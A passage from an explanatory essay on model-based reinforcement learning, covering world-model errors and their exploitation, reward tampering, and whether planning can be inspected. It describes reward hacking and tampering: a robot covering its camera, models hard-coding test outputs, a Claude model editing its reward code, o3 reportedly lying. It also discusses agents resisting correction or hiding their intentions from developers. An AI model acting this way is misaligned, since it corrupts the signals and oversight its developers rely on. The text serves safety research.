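One problem is that errors compound over a rollout, since each prediction becomes the input for the next. A model that places a robot 1 cm too far left at every step will be a metre off after 100 steps, even on a familiar floor. Another is that a model can be badly wrong at the first step if its training data contain nothing like the current situation, for example if the robot is on a wet ramp and every recording shows a dry one. The third problem comes from selection, because a planner that compares many plans tends to pick one that the model overrates, even if the model is right on average and each plan is only one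 step long.

### The simulation lemma

A result from 2002, the simulation lemma, limits the damage that compounding can do. It compares a policy's value in the real environment with its value in the model. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the predicted reward is never off by more than ε, and that the model never assigns more than a share δ of the probability to the wrong next states. Then

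$$|V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{model}}|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. The effect of a reward error grows in proportion to this horizon, while the effect of an error about the next state grows with the square of the horizon, because a wrong next state also changes all the later rewards.

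With γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10. If the rewards are correct and δ is 1%, the formula allows a gap of 0.9. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the smallest limit that always holds. After t steps, the model and reality still agree on at least 0.99ᵗ of the probability, so the gap is at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.9^{t}\,(1-0.99^{t})=10-\frac{1}{1-0.9\times0.99}=0.83$$

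The gap reaches this limit for a simple machine that gives a reward of 1 at each step until it breaks. The machine has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, but the model predicts that it never breaks. At γ = 0.99, this 1% error produces a gap of about 50 between the predicted and true values, out of a possible 100.

These figures apply to evaluating a single policy. A planner's model may underestimate the value of the best policy and also overestimate the value of the one the planner picks, so the loss from acting on the model can be up to twice as large, or 1.65 at γ = 0.9.

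The lemma also assumes that the 1% error holds everywhere, including in situations the model has never seen, but developers can measure the error only on data they have. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that uses this measured error and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar bound. With γ = 0.9, a measured error of 1% and a new policy that acts differently 10% of the time, the bound on the loss is 41.8. The largest possible loss is 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. Real models did better than the bound. Their errors grew as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the models had more training data.

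### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose that every plan is truly worth 0, and that the model's predictions have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average result then depends on how many plans the planner compares:

| Plans compared | Predicted value of the best-looking plan | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
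| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data.

Searching still helps when some plans are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement of the best-looking plan's value as (1 − h²)σκ, where κ is the figure from the middle column of the table, σ is the standard deviation of the predicted values, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between plans. If the true values, like the errors, have a standard deviation of 1, then h² is one half and σ is 1.41. On average, the best-looking of 1,000 plans then appears 4.6 better than the average plan but is actually 2.3 better.

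The delivery robot has only two routes, but a single error in its model is enough to make it choose the worse one. The ramp throws the robot one time in ten, which makes the short route worth 7. If the model underestimates the risk as 2%, that route looks worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4, and the planner chooses it over the long route, which is worth 8. If the model had instead overestimated the risk by the same amount, as 18%, the short route would have looked worth 4.6, and the planner would still have chosen the better route.

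*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this kind of reversal to define model exploitation: the model ranks one policy above another, and reality ranks them the other way round. It proves that if an agent can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, every model has such reversals unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The reversals may be too small to matter, however. None can exceed a size of e in both the model and reality as long as the effective horizon is at most

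$$H=\frac{(1+e)+\sqrt{(1-e)^2+4e/\delta}}{2}$$

For e = 1 and an error δ of 1%, H is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.1% extends H to about 33 steps, so planning about three times as far ahead requires a model ten times as accurate.

### The Doom experiment

The best-known demonstration comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*. In their version of the video game Doom, the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a world model on them and then trained a small policy entirely inside the model.

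In early attempts, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy could also read the world model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses what happens next. These are the average scores:

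| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the policies with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. The result at that temperature therefore reflects a fault in the model more than the policy exploiting it, while the vanishing fireballs are a clear case of exploitation.

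More randomness made the tricks less reliable, and at a temperature of 1.15 the policy did better in the game than in the model. At 1.30, surviving in the model was so hard that the policy learned less. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the policies in the real game to find out which temperature was best.

### Robots and language models in 2026

Video models have improved greatly since 2018, but policies still find errors in them. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that had to pick up a box. During training, the policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, at which point the model predicted that the box would teleport into its grasp. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a simulated arm's world model predicted that a cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp.

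In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors matter. They took a robot policy trained by imitation and improved it with several methods, allowing each 2,500 attempts per set of tasks in a simulated target environment. WMPO, an earlier method, trains the policy inside a video model without special protection against errors. WoVR uses a more stable video model, starts some rollouts near the point where the policy tends to fail, and updates the video model once with the improved policy's attempts.

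| Training | Success, average of four sets | Success, long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without a world model | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WMPO brought no gain on the long tasks, as one would expect from compounding errors. On a real Franka arm, the success rate was 51% after imitation, 64% with WMPO and 80% with WoVR.

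Drift is harder to see in language world models. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models as simulators and found them much less accurate for operations that change the environment than for those that leave it unchanged. For example, a simulator might list a shopping cart's contents correctly but still show an item after the agent has deleted it. Nothing in the reply looks wrong, and later replies build on the mistake.

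Simulated users can make an agent's task too easy. Li and colleagues describe a model trained on 384,000 real conversations to imitate users. When it replaced GPT-4o in the role of the user, agents succeeded far less often, apparently because GPT-4o had been too cooperative.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* considers whether its agents might be exploiting quirks of the simulator or answers leaked from the simulator's instructions. It rules this out because the agents also improved in real environments. That improvement shows that the agents learned something useful, but they could still have picked up some habits that work only in simulation.

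### Remedies and their costs

**Short rollouts** give errors less time to build up. Janner and colleagues start each imagined rollout from a state the agent has visited in the real environment and follow it for only a few steps. For a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule began with one-step rollouts and increased their length to 15 steps. Using one step throughout kept much of the benefit, while 200-step rollouts worked less well and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, the policies' returns in the model closely matched those in the real environment, so there was little sign that the policies exploited the model's errors. However, the agent needs real states from every part of the task and has to rely on a value estimate for everything beyond the last step.

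**Ensembles** are groups of models trained on different samples of the same data. Their predictions tend to agree in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. Janner and colleagues pick a member at random for each prediction, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit one member's mistake. Training and running several models multiplies the computation, and all the members can make the same mistake if the data are misleading.

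**Uncertainty penalties** lower a plan's score when the models' predictions disagree. Suppose five models estimate the risk on the ramp at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The short route's average value across the models is 8.5, so a planner that uses the average will take it. The standard deviation of the five values is about 1.6. Subtracting it leaves 6.9, so the planner takes the long route. If all five models predict 2%, there is no penalty and the robot takes the ramp.

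The penalty also has a drawback when the ramp is safe, because the robot never finds out. One of Sutton's Dyna agents discovered a shortcut because of a bonus for untried actions. A penalty for uncertainty discourages such exploration, which suits an agent that must avoid experimenting. MOReL, a method from 2020, is stricter and ends a predicted run at any highly uncertain step. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead scores how unrealistic a predicted robot video seems and uses the score to limit the video's influence on training.

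**Fresh real data** correct the model itself. The humanoid's developers ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, recorded the results, and retrained the model on them. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* did the same with the simulated arm. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another, which needed two rounds. The paper does not establish when exploitation will return. Collecting the data also requires carrying out flawed plans. A missed grasp is harmless, but the delivery robot would have to fall before the new data could correct its model of the ramp.

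Developers can sometimes reduce a model's errors without collecting more data. In the collection that Hansen and Wang used, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the video frames and the 20 smallest supplied 0.7%. Sampling every task equally often during training reduced the model's errors at no extra cost.

For language models, Li and colleagues describe another option, which is to keep the environment's state in a real database so that a deleted item stays deleted. This works only where someone can write down the rules.

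According to *WoVR+* (2026), most methods for training robot policies in world models still address at most one of these problems.

### What the five systems do

| System | Main protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Plays new real games; its policy network steers the search towards familiar moves | Needs an environment where it can fail freely |
| Dreamer 4 | Starts rollouts from real clips; penalizes behaviour unlike that of human players | Never corrects its frozen world model |
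| V-JEPA 2 | Plans one small movement, then takes a new picture | Needs people to supply the intermediate goals |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Gives the simulator a database or detailed instructions | Gets no real feedback while the agent trains |
| World Model RL | Runs about a tenth of the groups for real | Can't fix a wrong ranking of two programs |

None of the five uses an ensemble. Ensembles were practical for the small networks in Janner and colleagues' experiments, but using several copies of a model with billions of parameters takes much more compute. Hansen and Wang's method of predicting the same frame from different noise gives a similar sign of likely errors with a single model.

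Dreamer 4 and Qwen-AgentWorld, the two systems that train the agent without real feedback, instead restrict what the agent may do or what the simulator may generate.

### When to do without a world model

A model-free learner such as DeepSeek-R1 has no world model whose errors it could exploit, but it can still exploit a flaw in its real reward, for example by writing an incorrect program that passes incomplete tests. Such a learner is also subject to the selection effect, since a few lucky trips can make the ramp look better than it is. But every further trip is real and helps correct the estimate.

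Model-free learning is therefore the better choice when real attempts take few enough resources and do little enough harm that the learner can make many more of them. Janner and colleagues' model-based method learned to control a simulated four-legged robot in 300,000 steps, while a good model-free method needed 3 million to do as well.

When real attempts are scarce, even a flawed world model can be a better choice than model-free training. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, WMPO gained more than twice as much as model-free training from the same number of attempts, though neither helped much with long tasks. Yang and colleagues require that some real results remain available for World Model RL. Without real results, a model-free learner can't learn by trial and error either, and imitating recorded behaviour may be the safest option.

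A world model doesn't remove the risk of a badly chosen reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would reverse it too. However, some wrong rewards cause reversals that no wrong world model could. Suppose an agent has to choose between always pressing a red button and always pressing a green one, and its reward depends only on the colour of the button it presses. Rewarding the wrong colour would make the agent prefer the wrong button, but no mistake in predicting what happens next would.

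## What a planning agent ends up pursuing

An agent can pursue the wrong goal because its designers specified the wrong reward, for example by rewarding it for pressing a button of the wrong colour. Even a correctly specified reward can fail if the agent interferes with the process that produces it, which researchers call reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two forms. An agent can change the reward function, for example by editing the program that computes the reward, or it can change the information the function receives, for example by covering a sensor.

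Planners may be especially prone to tampering, because they look for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and that plan could involve tampering.

### A robot that gets its reward through a camera

Suppose a warehouse robot has to fill a shelf with ten parcels. A camera takes a picture of the shelf every minute, a program counts the parcels in the picture, and the robot gets a reward of 0.1 for each parcel counted. The count is always right during training. The robot learns a world model that predicts the reward and uses the model to plan.

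The argument that this robot would tamper has four premises:

1. The robot ranks its plans by predicted reward.
2. It learned to predict reward from a signal that a physical process produces, in this case a camera, a cable and a program.
3. The training data fit two explanations equally well. The reward could depend on the parcels on the shelf or on the parcels in the picture.
4. The robot is able to carry out a plan that separates the two, such as hanging a photograph of a full shelf in front of the lens, and this plan gets more reward than carrying parcels.

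If all four hold and the robot takes the second explanation seriously enough, it will hang up the photograph and stop working.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues in general terms for the third premise. People send an agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and nothing it observes can prove this wrong. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent considers that it might get a reward whenever its camera detects a smile.

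For the warehouse robot, the explanation based on the picture is also the correct one, because the program has no direct access to the shelf. Improving the world model therefore doesn't help here, though it does help against model exploitation. If the robot holds up the photograph for one minute as an experiment, it will learn that the trick works.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, calculate when an ideal agent would take the risk without such a test. Their agent may have access to a "delusion box", a device that can replace everything it observes, including the reward. It believes with probability P that the box exists. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Honest work brings an average of r̄ if the box exists. If it doesn't, Ring and Orseau generously allow honest work to bring the maximum of 1. The box is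 then the better choice once P > P·r̄ + (1 − P), or

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work keeps the shelf 60% full on average, the agent will use the box once it is 71% sure the box exists. If honest work keeps the shelf 90% full, the agent has to be 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau also consider agents without a reward signal. An agent that seeks a particular observation will use the box to produce it. An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly will use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to stop using the box, because the box gives it no information about the world outside.

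The warehouse robot could still lose its maximum reward if someone took the photograph down. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave like an agent whose only purpose is keeping its own code intact. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue that reinforcement learning gives agents an incentive to gain power so that they can control their reward. Both arguments concern idealised agents with more computation than any real machine could have.

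### Where the premises can fail

The first premise is true of a planner by construction, but few planners add up predicted rewards all the way to the end of a task. MuZero, for example, relies on its value network to estimate the later rewards. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on agents of this kind, points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) that the value network can disagree with the reward. He gives the example of an addictive drug, which would be rewarding to take but which many people refuse because they don't want to become addicts. A planner might refuse to tamper for a similar reason, but the same disagreement could also lead it to resist its developers' corrections. Byrnes notes that some alcoholics change their own reward to fit what they already value by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

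The second premise holds for any reward, including ratings that people type in, but the agent may be unable to affect the machine that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues write that tampering can occur when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its rewards, most obviously when it keeps learning after deployment. They expect many of their results to apply in some form to agents that learn from recorded data, but they don't work out how.

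Developers can attack the third premise by adding data. They could hang photographs in front of the camera themselves and give the robot no reward for those pictures, which would teach it to avoid photographs. However, the new data would still fit the theory that reward is whatever number arrives through the cable, so the robot could still favour a trick the developers hadn't thought of. How a neural network would generalise from such data is an open question, and it won't necessarily learn the dangerous explanation just because both explanations fit equally well.

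The fourth premise is false for most agents today. A robot that has never seen anyone cover a lens has little basis for predicting what covering one would do, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's predictions were poor for actions the agent rarely took. Everitt and colleagues also say that current agents mostly lack the ability to tamper seriously. They mention one possible exception, that social media algorithms may influence users' emotions to get more likes. They also cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. This premise becomes easier to satisfy as agents get better world models and more access to computers.

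### Turner's objection

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with rewards does not normally produce an agent that pursues reward. In Turner's account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. This strengthens recognising trash, picking it up and carrying it to the can. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because it was never rewarded for thinking about the button. It may even have a reason not to press it, since doing so would make the robot care about the button, and the trash would then stay on the floor.

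Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people have other goals.

In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defends a version of the reply. He argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to do better than trying to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking approach over time. Byrnes thinks an agent could come to value the task, the reward or both, and would soften Turner's claim to say that the agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

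Christiano's argument depends on how often the reward differs from the task during training. The two never differ for the warehouse robot unless it experiments, so a robot that pursues the reward has no advantage over one that pursues the task. They differ constantly for a chatbot whose raters make mistakes, and the chatbot can always earn slightly more reward by working out what the raters will like.

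Turner's thesis is narrower than its title suggests. A note added in September 2023 says the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO. Turner also agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that computes the plan with the highest expected reward, would tamper, but considers this irrelevant because real training doesn't produce anything like AIXI. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, doubts that the argument works for planners. He argues that an agent that can predict how a reward will change its later behaviour can also predict the reward itself, and should pursue it. He bets that EfficientZero, the data-efficient version of MuZero, would do so in a test. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has objected more generally that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

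The objection seems right for the search in a program like MuZero. Programmers wrote the search for predicted reward into the agent, so training doesn't have to produce it. Turner's account still applies to the learned networks that guide this search. If the policy network gives almost no probability to touching the camera, the search may never reach that plan. The value network may also give the plan's outcome a low value.

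### What MuZero and Dreamer 4 could tamper with

In Atari, MuZero's rewards come from the game's score, so its reward predictor represents the score rather than what a person might admire in good play. Its designers chose the score as the task, so the two explanations in the third premise hardly differ here.

MuZero also has no way to tamper with its reward in these games, because the joystick can't affect the program that computes it, unless a game contains a bug like the one in Super Mario. If MuZero happened to trigger such a bug while playing, it would save the inflated reward, learn to predict it and search for it in later games. A robot that used MuZero's algorithm and kept learning in the warehouse would satisfy the first two premises. Whether it tampered would depend on what it could physically do and what it had tried.

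Dreamer 4's reward predictor uses only compressed video, not the game's record of events, so it predicts whether a scene looks like one in which a player has just mined a log or crafted a tool. During imagination training, the policy could gain reward by producing misleading scenes, which would be model exploitation. The policy couldn't alter the reward predictor, because imagined key presses don't change the network's weights.

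In the real game, Dreamer 4 receives no reward and stops learning, so it has no reward signal to take control of. It follows the policy it learned in training and doesn't plan when it acts. Turner's account of strengthened habits fits it better than the four-premise argument does. This would change if developers added data from the real environment, as Hafner and colleagues suggest, and also let the agent earn rewards there.

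### Scoring the shelf instead of the picture

Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. The warehouse robot would use its camera to estimate how many parcels are on the shelf, and score each plan by how many parcels its world model predicts will be there. The model predicts that the photograph plan would make the camera show a full shelf while the real shelf is empty, so the plan scores 0.

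A model-based utility function requires an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than tampering. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself trying to dry his hair.

Finding the part of the model that represents the shelf is harder. A latent state like MuZero's may not contain a separate count of parcels. People can decode one like Dreamer 4's into a picture, but the robot could fake a picture. Developers could train a network to read the number of parcels from the latent state, but if its training labels came from the same camera, the network might learn to count the parcels in the picture instead of those on the shelf.

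### Judging the future by today's reward function

A second repair goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the co-author of the Doom experiment, who described it in 2007. An agent could raise its future reward by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. Schmidhuber's agent gains nothing from this because it evaluates its predicted future with the reward function that it has now. If Θₜ is the reward function in force at time t and the agent is choosing at time k, the quantity it tries to make large changes from the first sum to the second:

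$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

If the warehouse robot considers replacing the counting program with one that always reports ten parcels, it scores that plan by applying the present program to the predicted picture. The picture shows an empty shelf, so the plan scores 0. The photograph would still get a high score, because the present program would count ten parcels in it. This repair therefore works against changes to the reward function but not against changes to its input, which Hibbard's repair addresses. Everitt and colleagues argue that combining such principles can remove the incentive for both kinds of change.

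The current reward function may itself be wrong, and then people need to be able to change it. Everitt and colleagues study this in a small grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function starts out favouring rocks. It becomes correct if the agent crosses the user's square. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An optimal agent's behaviour depends on how it evaluates its plans:

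| Reward function that the agent uses to plan | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whichever one is in force at each later step | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Today's, allowing for the fact that a new one would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Today's, ignoring that fact | Doesn't avoid the user or switch the rewards, and collects diamonds |
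| Its best estimate of what the user intends | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| The one the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

The second agent doesn't tamper to get easy reward, but it does protect a mistaken goal. The third avoids this because it plans as if its reward function would never change. It therefore has no reason to prevent a correction, but it also has no reason to protect the function from accidental damage.

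The last two agents can plan for a correction. However, an agent that estimates the user's intentions needs the right assumptions about how people express them, or it may treat a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also go too far in trying to learn those intentions, for example by forcefully questioning the user.

These results come from analysing ideal agents, so they don't show which kind of agent a trained network would become. They also rest on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This could fail if others can inspect the agent, because it might change its own reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

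### Training one step at a time

The third repair limits how far ahead training looks. *MONA* (2025), which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", comes from Google DeepMind. It gives each action a reward in two parts,

$$r^{I}+r^{A}$$

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training makes this sum large for each action and ignores the rewards that follow.

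Suppose the warehouse robot fetches the photograph in one step, hangs it up in the next, and gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary training credits fetching with 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 9. Under MONA, fetching brings no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use for a photograph doesn't approve of it. Training therefore doesn't encourage the robot to fetch the photograph, even if the overseer has no idea what it is for.

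If the photograph is already within reach, the agent still gets an immediate reward for hanging it up. *MONA* presents this as a trade-off, because an overseer can more easily spot a single bad action than a plan made of actions that each look harmless.

MONA has some experimental support from the DeepMind team's tests on two language-model tasks and in a grid world with a camera. In one of the language tasks, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which the camera would stop it. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera's view and push in more boxes. MONA prevented both strategies. These were short tasks with a known trick, so they don't show how well MONA would work on long projects.

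Its drawback is that the agent can learn a long-term plan only if the overseer approves of the steps. Byrnes considers this too limiting for very capable AI. Cohen and colleagues also discuss myopia, along with imitation, risk aversion and other possible fixes, and have concerns about all of them.

### The dispute over the "era of experience"

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and MuZero, and Richard Sutton, who developed Dyna, want agents to rely far more on rewards from the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. They prefer rewards based on measurements, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, to rewards based on the opinions of human judges, who can't reward a good strategy that they fail to appreciate. In their proposal, a world model predicts the effects of an action,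 including its reward. For example, a health assistant could predict how recommending a gym would change a person's sleep. Such an agent would satisfy the first two premises by design.

To keep the reward in line with what people want, Silver and Sutton suggest learning on two levels. A neural network combines measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal, and the user's feedback adjusts that network. If the agent started to make too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other, and they acknowledge that it can't guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect real-world trials to slow AI self-improvement, since the trials take time. The more of these trials a world model can replace, the less they will slow it.

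Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but thinks the safety plan would fail. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, a capable agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied. The second level of learning only chooses between rewards of this kind, and Byrnes argues that choosing flexibly among them doesn't help because they are all dangerous.

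He also expects the usual method of correction to stop working. Today, developers who see an agent misbehave can turn it off, change the reward and train it again. An agent that plans well enough will predict this and may hide its intentions until nobody can stop it.

The rocks and diamonds example helps show where the disagreement lies. Silver and Sutton's corrections would work on an agent that ignores future changes to its reward, but an agent that takes them into account has an incentive to avoid the correction, as the second agent in the table avoids the user. Silver and Sutton don't say how they would ensure they get the first kind of agent.

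A defender of their plan could say that an agent will form its values while it is still too weak to force anyone to do anything, and that people will punish its early attempts. This may be true, but safety would then depend on those values carrying over once the agent has far more options. Byrnes's prediction of a callous, deceptive agent also goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has built the kind of agent he describes.

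In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe will take an enormous amount of research. Sutton answered Byrnes on X. In a talk that Byrnes criticises, Sutton asks why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a keynote in which he called for people or machines with different goals to cooperate for mutual benefit. Against this line of thought, Byrnes argues that cooperation can end when one side becomes strong enough to take what it wants, as European colonists did in the Americas. Sutton's hopes for cooperation don't address what a particular reward function would lead an agent to do.

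Byrnes had earlier made a similar objection to LeCun's planning design, in which part of the cost function is fixed. Fixing the cost function prevents the system from changing it, but the system could still manipulate its input. V-JEPA 2's robot cannot change how the planner measures the distance to the goal photograph. But if it could hold a print of that photograph up to its camera, the measured distance would be close to zero and the cup would still be in the wrong place. This danger is hypothetical, because V-JEPA 2 plans only small arm movements and has no data on such tricks. The learned part of LeCun's cost function could also disagree with the fixed part, as in Byrnes's drug example.

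### Reward hacking without a planner

Reward hacking doesn't require planning. Qwen-AgentWorld, for example, learned to praise its own predictions without searching over the consequences.

Under GRPO, a model can learn to cheat without any foresight. Suppose only one attempt in a group passes a programming problem's tests, and only because it hard-codes the expected outputs. That attempt gets the same large advantage as an honest solution would, so training makes cheating more likely even though the model found it by chance.

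Cheating by a finished model is harder to interpret. After OpenAI released o3 in 2025, users reported many examples of it lying and cheating. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objects to calling this reward hacking, because the model gets no reward while people are using it. It may have learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded during training, but the users' examples don't show whether it was. He expects developers to correct such visible dishonesty with ordinary methods, but he doesn't find that reassuring about future agents that could conceal their dishonesty.

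Most of these cases are also not tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, since the model exploits a weak test or judge without interfering with it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic tested for tampering directly by training a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game, then letting it work where it could edit the code that computed its reward. The model edited that code in fewer than 1 in 500 of about 33,000 attempts. A language model can therefore tamper with its reward even without a separate world model.

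Turner's essay leaves open how far its argument applies to language models that have learned from text before reinforcement learning begins. In the trash example, training can't strengthen the robot's thoughts about reward because the robot has none. A language model was trained on text about rewards, tests and AI systems that cheat, so it can have such thoughts from the first step of reinforcement learning.

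Planning changes when a trick for earning reward can first appear. A model-free agent usually has to try a trick before training can reinforce it, so developers have a chance to find the early attempts in their records. A planner with an accurate enough world model could use a trick the first time it became possible. A language model that reasons at length might do the same by working through the consequences in text that developers may be able to read.

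## Whether an agent's planning can be seen

A common argument for explicit planners is that people may be able to inspect their predictions and the plans they rejected, because these planners compare predicted outcomes. Developers who could read the warehouse robot's plan before it acted could stop it from hanging a photograph in front of its camera. If the delivery robot's log showed that it predicted falling on the ramp only 2% of the time, an engineer who knew the true risk could correct the figure before the robot fell. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that several AI safety proposals need an accurate predictive model to check plans in this way.

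### What people can inspect in these systems

People can inspect the moves in MuZero's search tree and their values. The positions it predicted are harder to read, because its latent states needn't mean anything to a person. In chess this hardly matters, since anyone can play the moves out on a board. A robot running the same algorithm would leave a list of motor commands and values, but no readable record of what it predicted would happen.

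Developers can decode Dreamer 4's predictions into video, but the agent makes none while it plays the real game, so it produces no plan for them to watch. They could instead start the world model from the current frame, let the policy act inside it and watch the resulting video. This would be a forecast of the agent's behaviour, no more accurate than the world model.

V-JEPA 2 predicts before each movement, but in latent states that people can't view directly. Qwen-AgentWorld's predictions are plain text, but they respond to actions the agent has already chosen, so they don't show what the agent plans to do. The predictions in World Model RL have the same limitation.

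So none of these five systems gives people a readable prediction when an agent chooses. WebDreamer comes closer because, before clicking, it describes in words what each possible click would do.

Even a readable prediction doesn't show why an agent prefers one outcome to another. Suppose the delivery robot predicts both routes correctly and takes the long one. It may do so to avoid a fall, or because the long route passes a charging station. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the robot's reason becomes clear only when someone moves the station. The value network's output doesn't reveal the reason either, because it is a single number.

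An explicit planner makes the reason for a choice easier to test. Developers can remove the charging station from the predicted state, feed that state to the value network and see whether the estimated value falls. With a latent state like MuZero's, they would first have to find out which numbers represent the station.

### Plans inside a model-free agent

The argument for explicit planners also assumes that other agents do no hidden planning. Researchers have tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

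In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network, DRC, on Sokoban by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. DRC has three layers and runs them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, while I2A, an agent that simulates the future with a learned model, solved 84%. DRC also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start. A planner would benefit from the extra time, but this evidence is only behavioural, and a large collection of learned habits might produce the same behaviour.

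In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another did the same for the agent's own path. Both used only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square, and both did far better than probes given the board itself.

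The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plan more closely matched what the agent later did.

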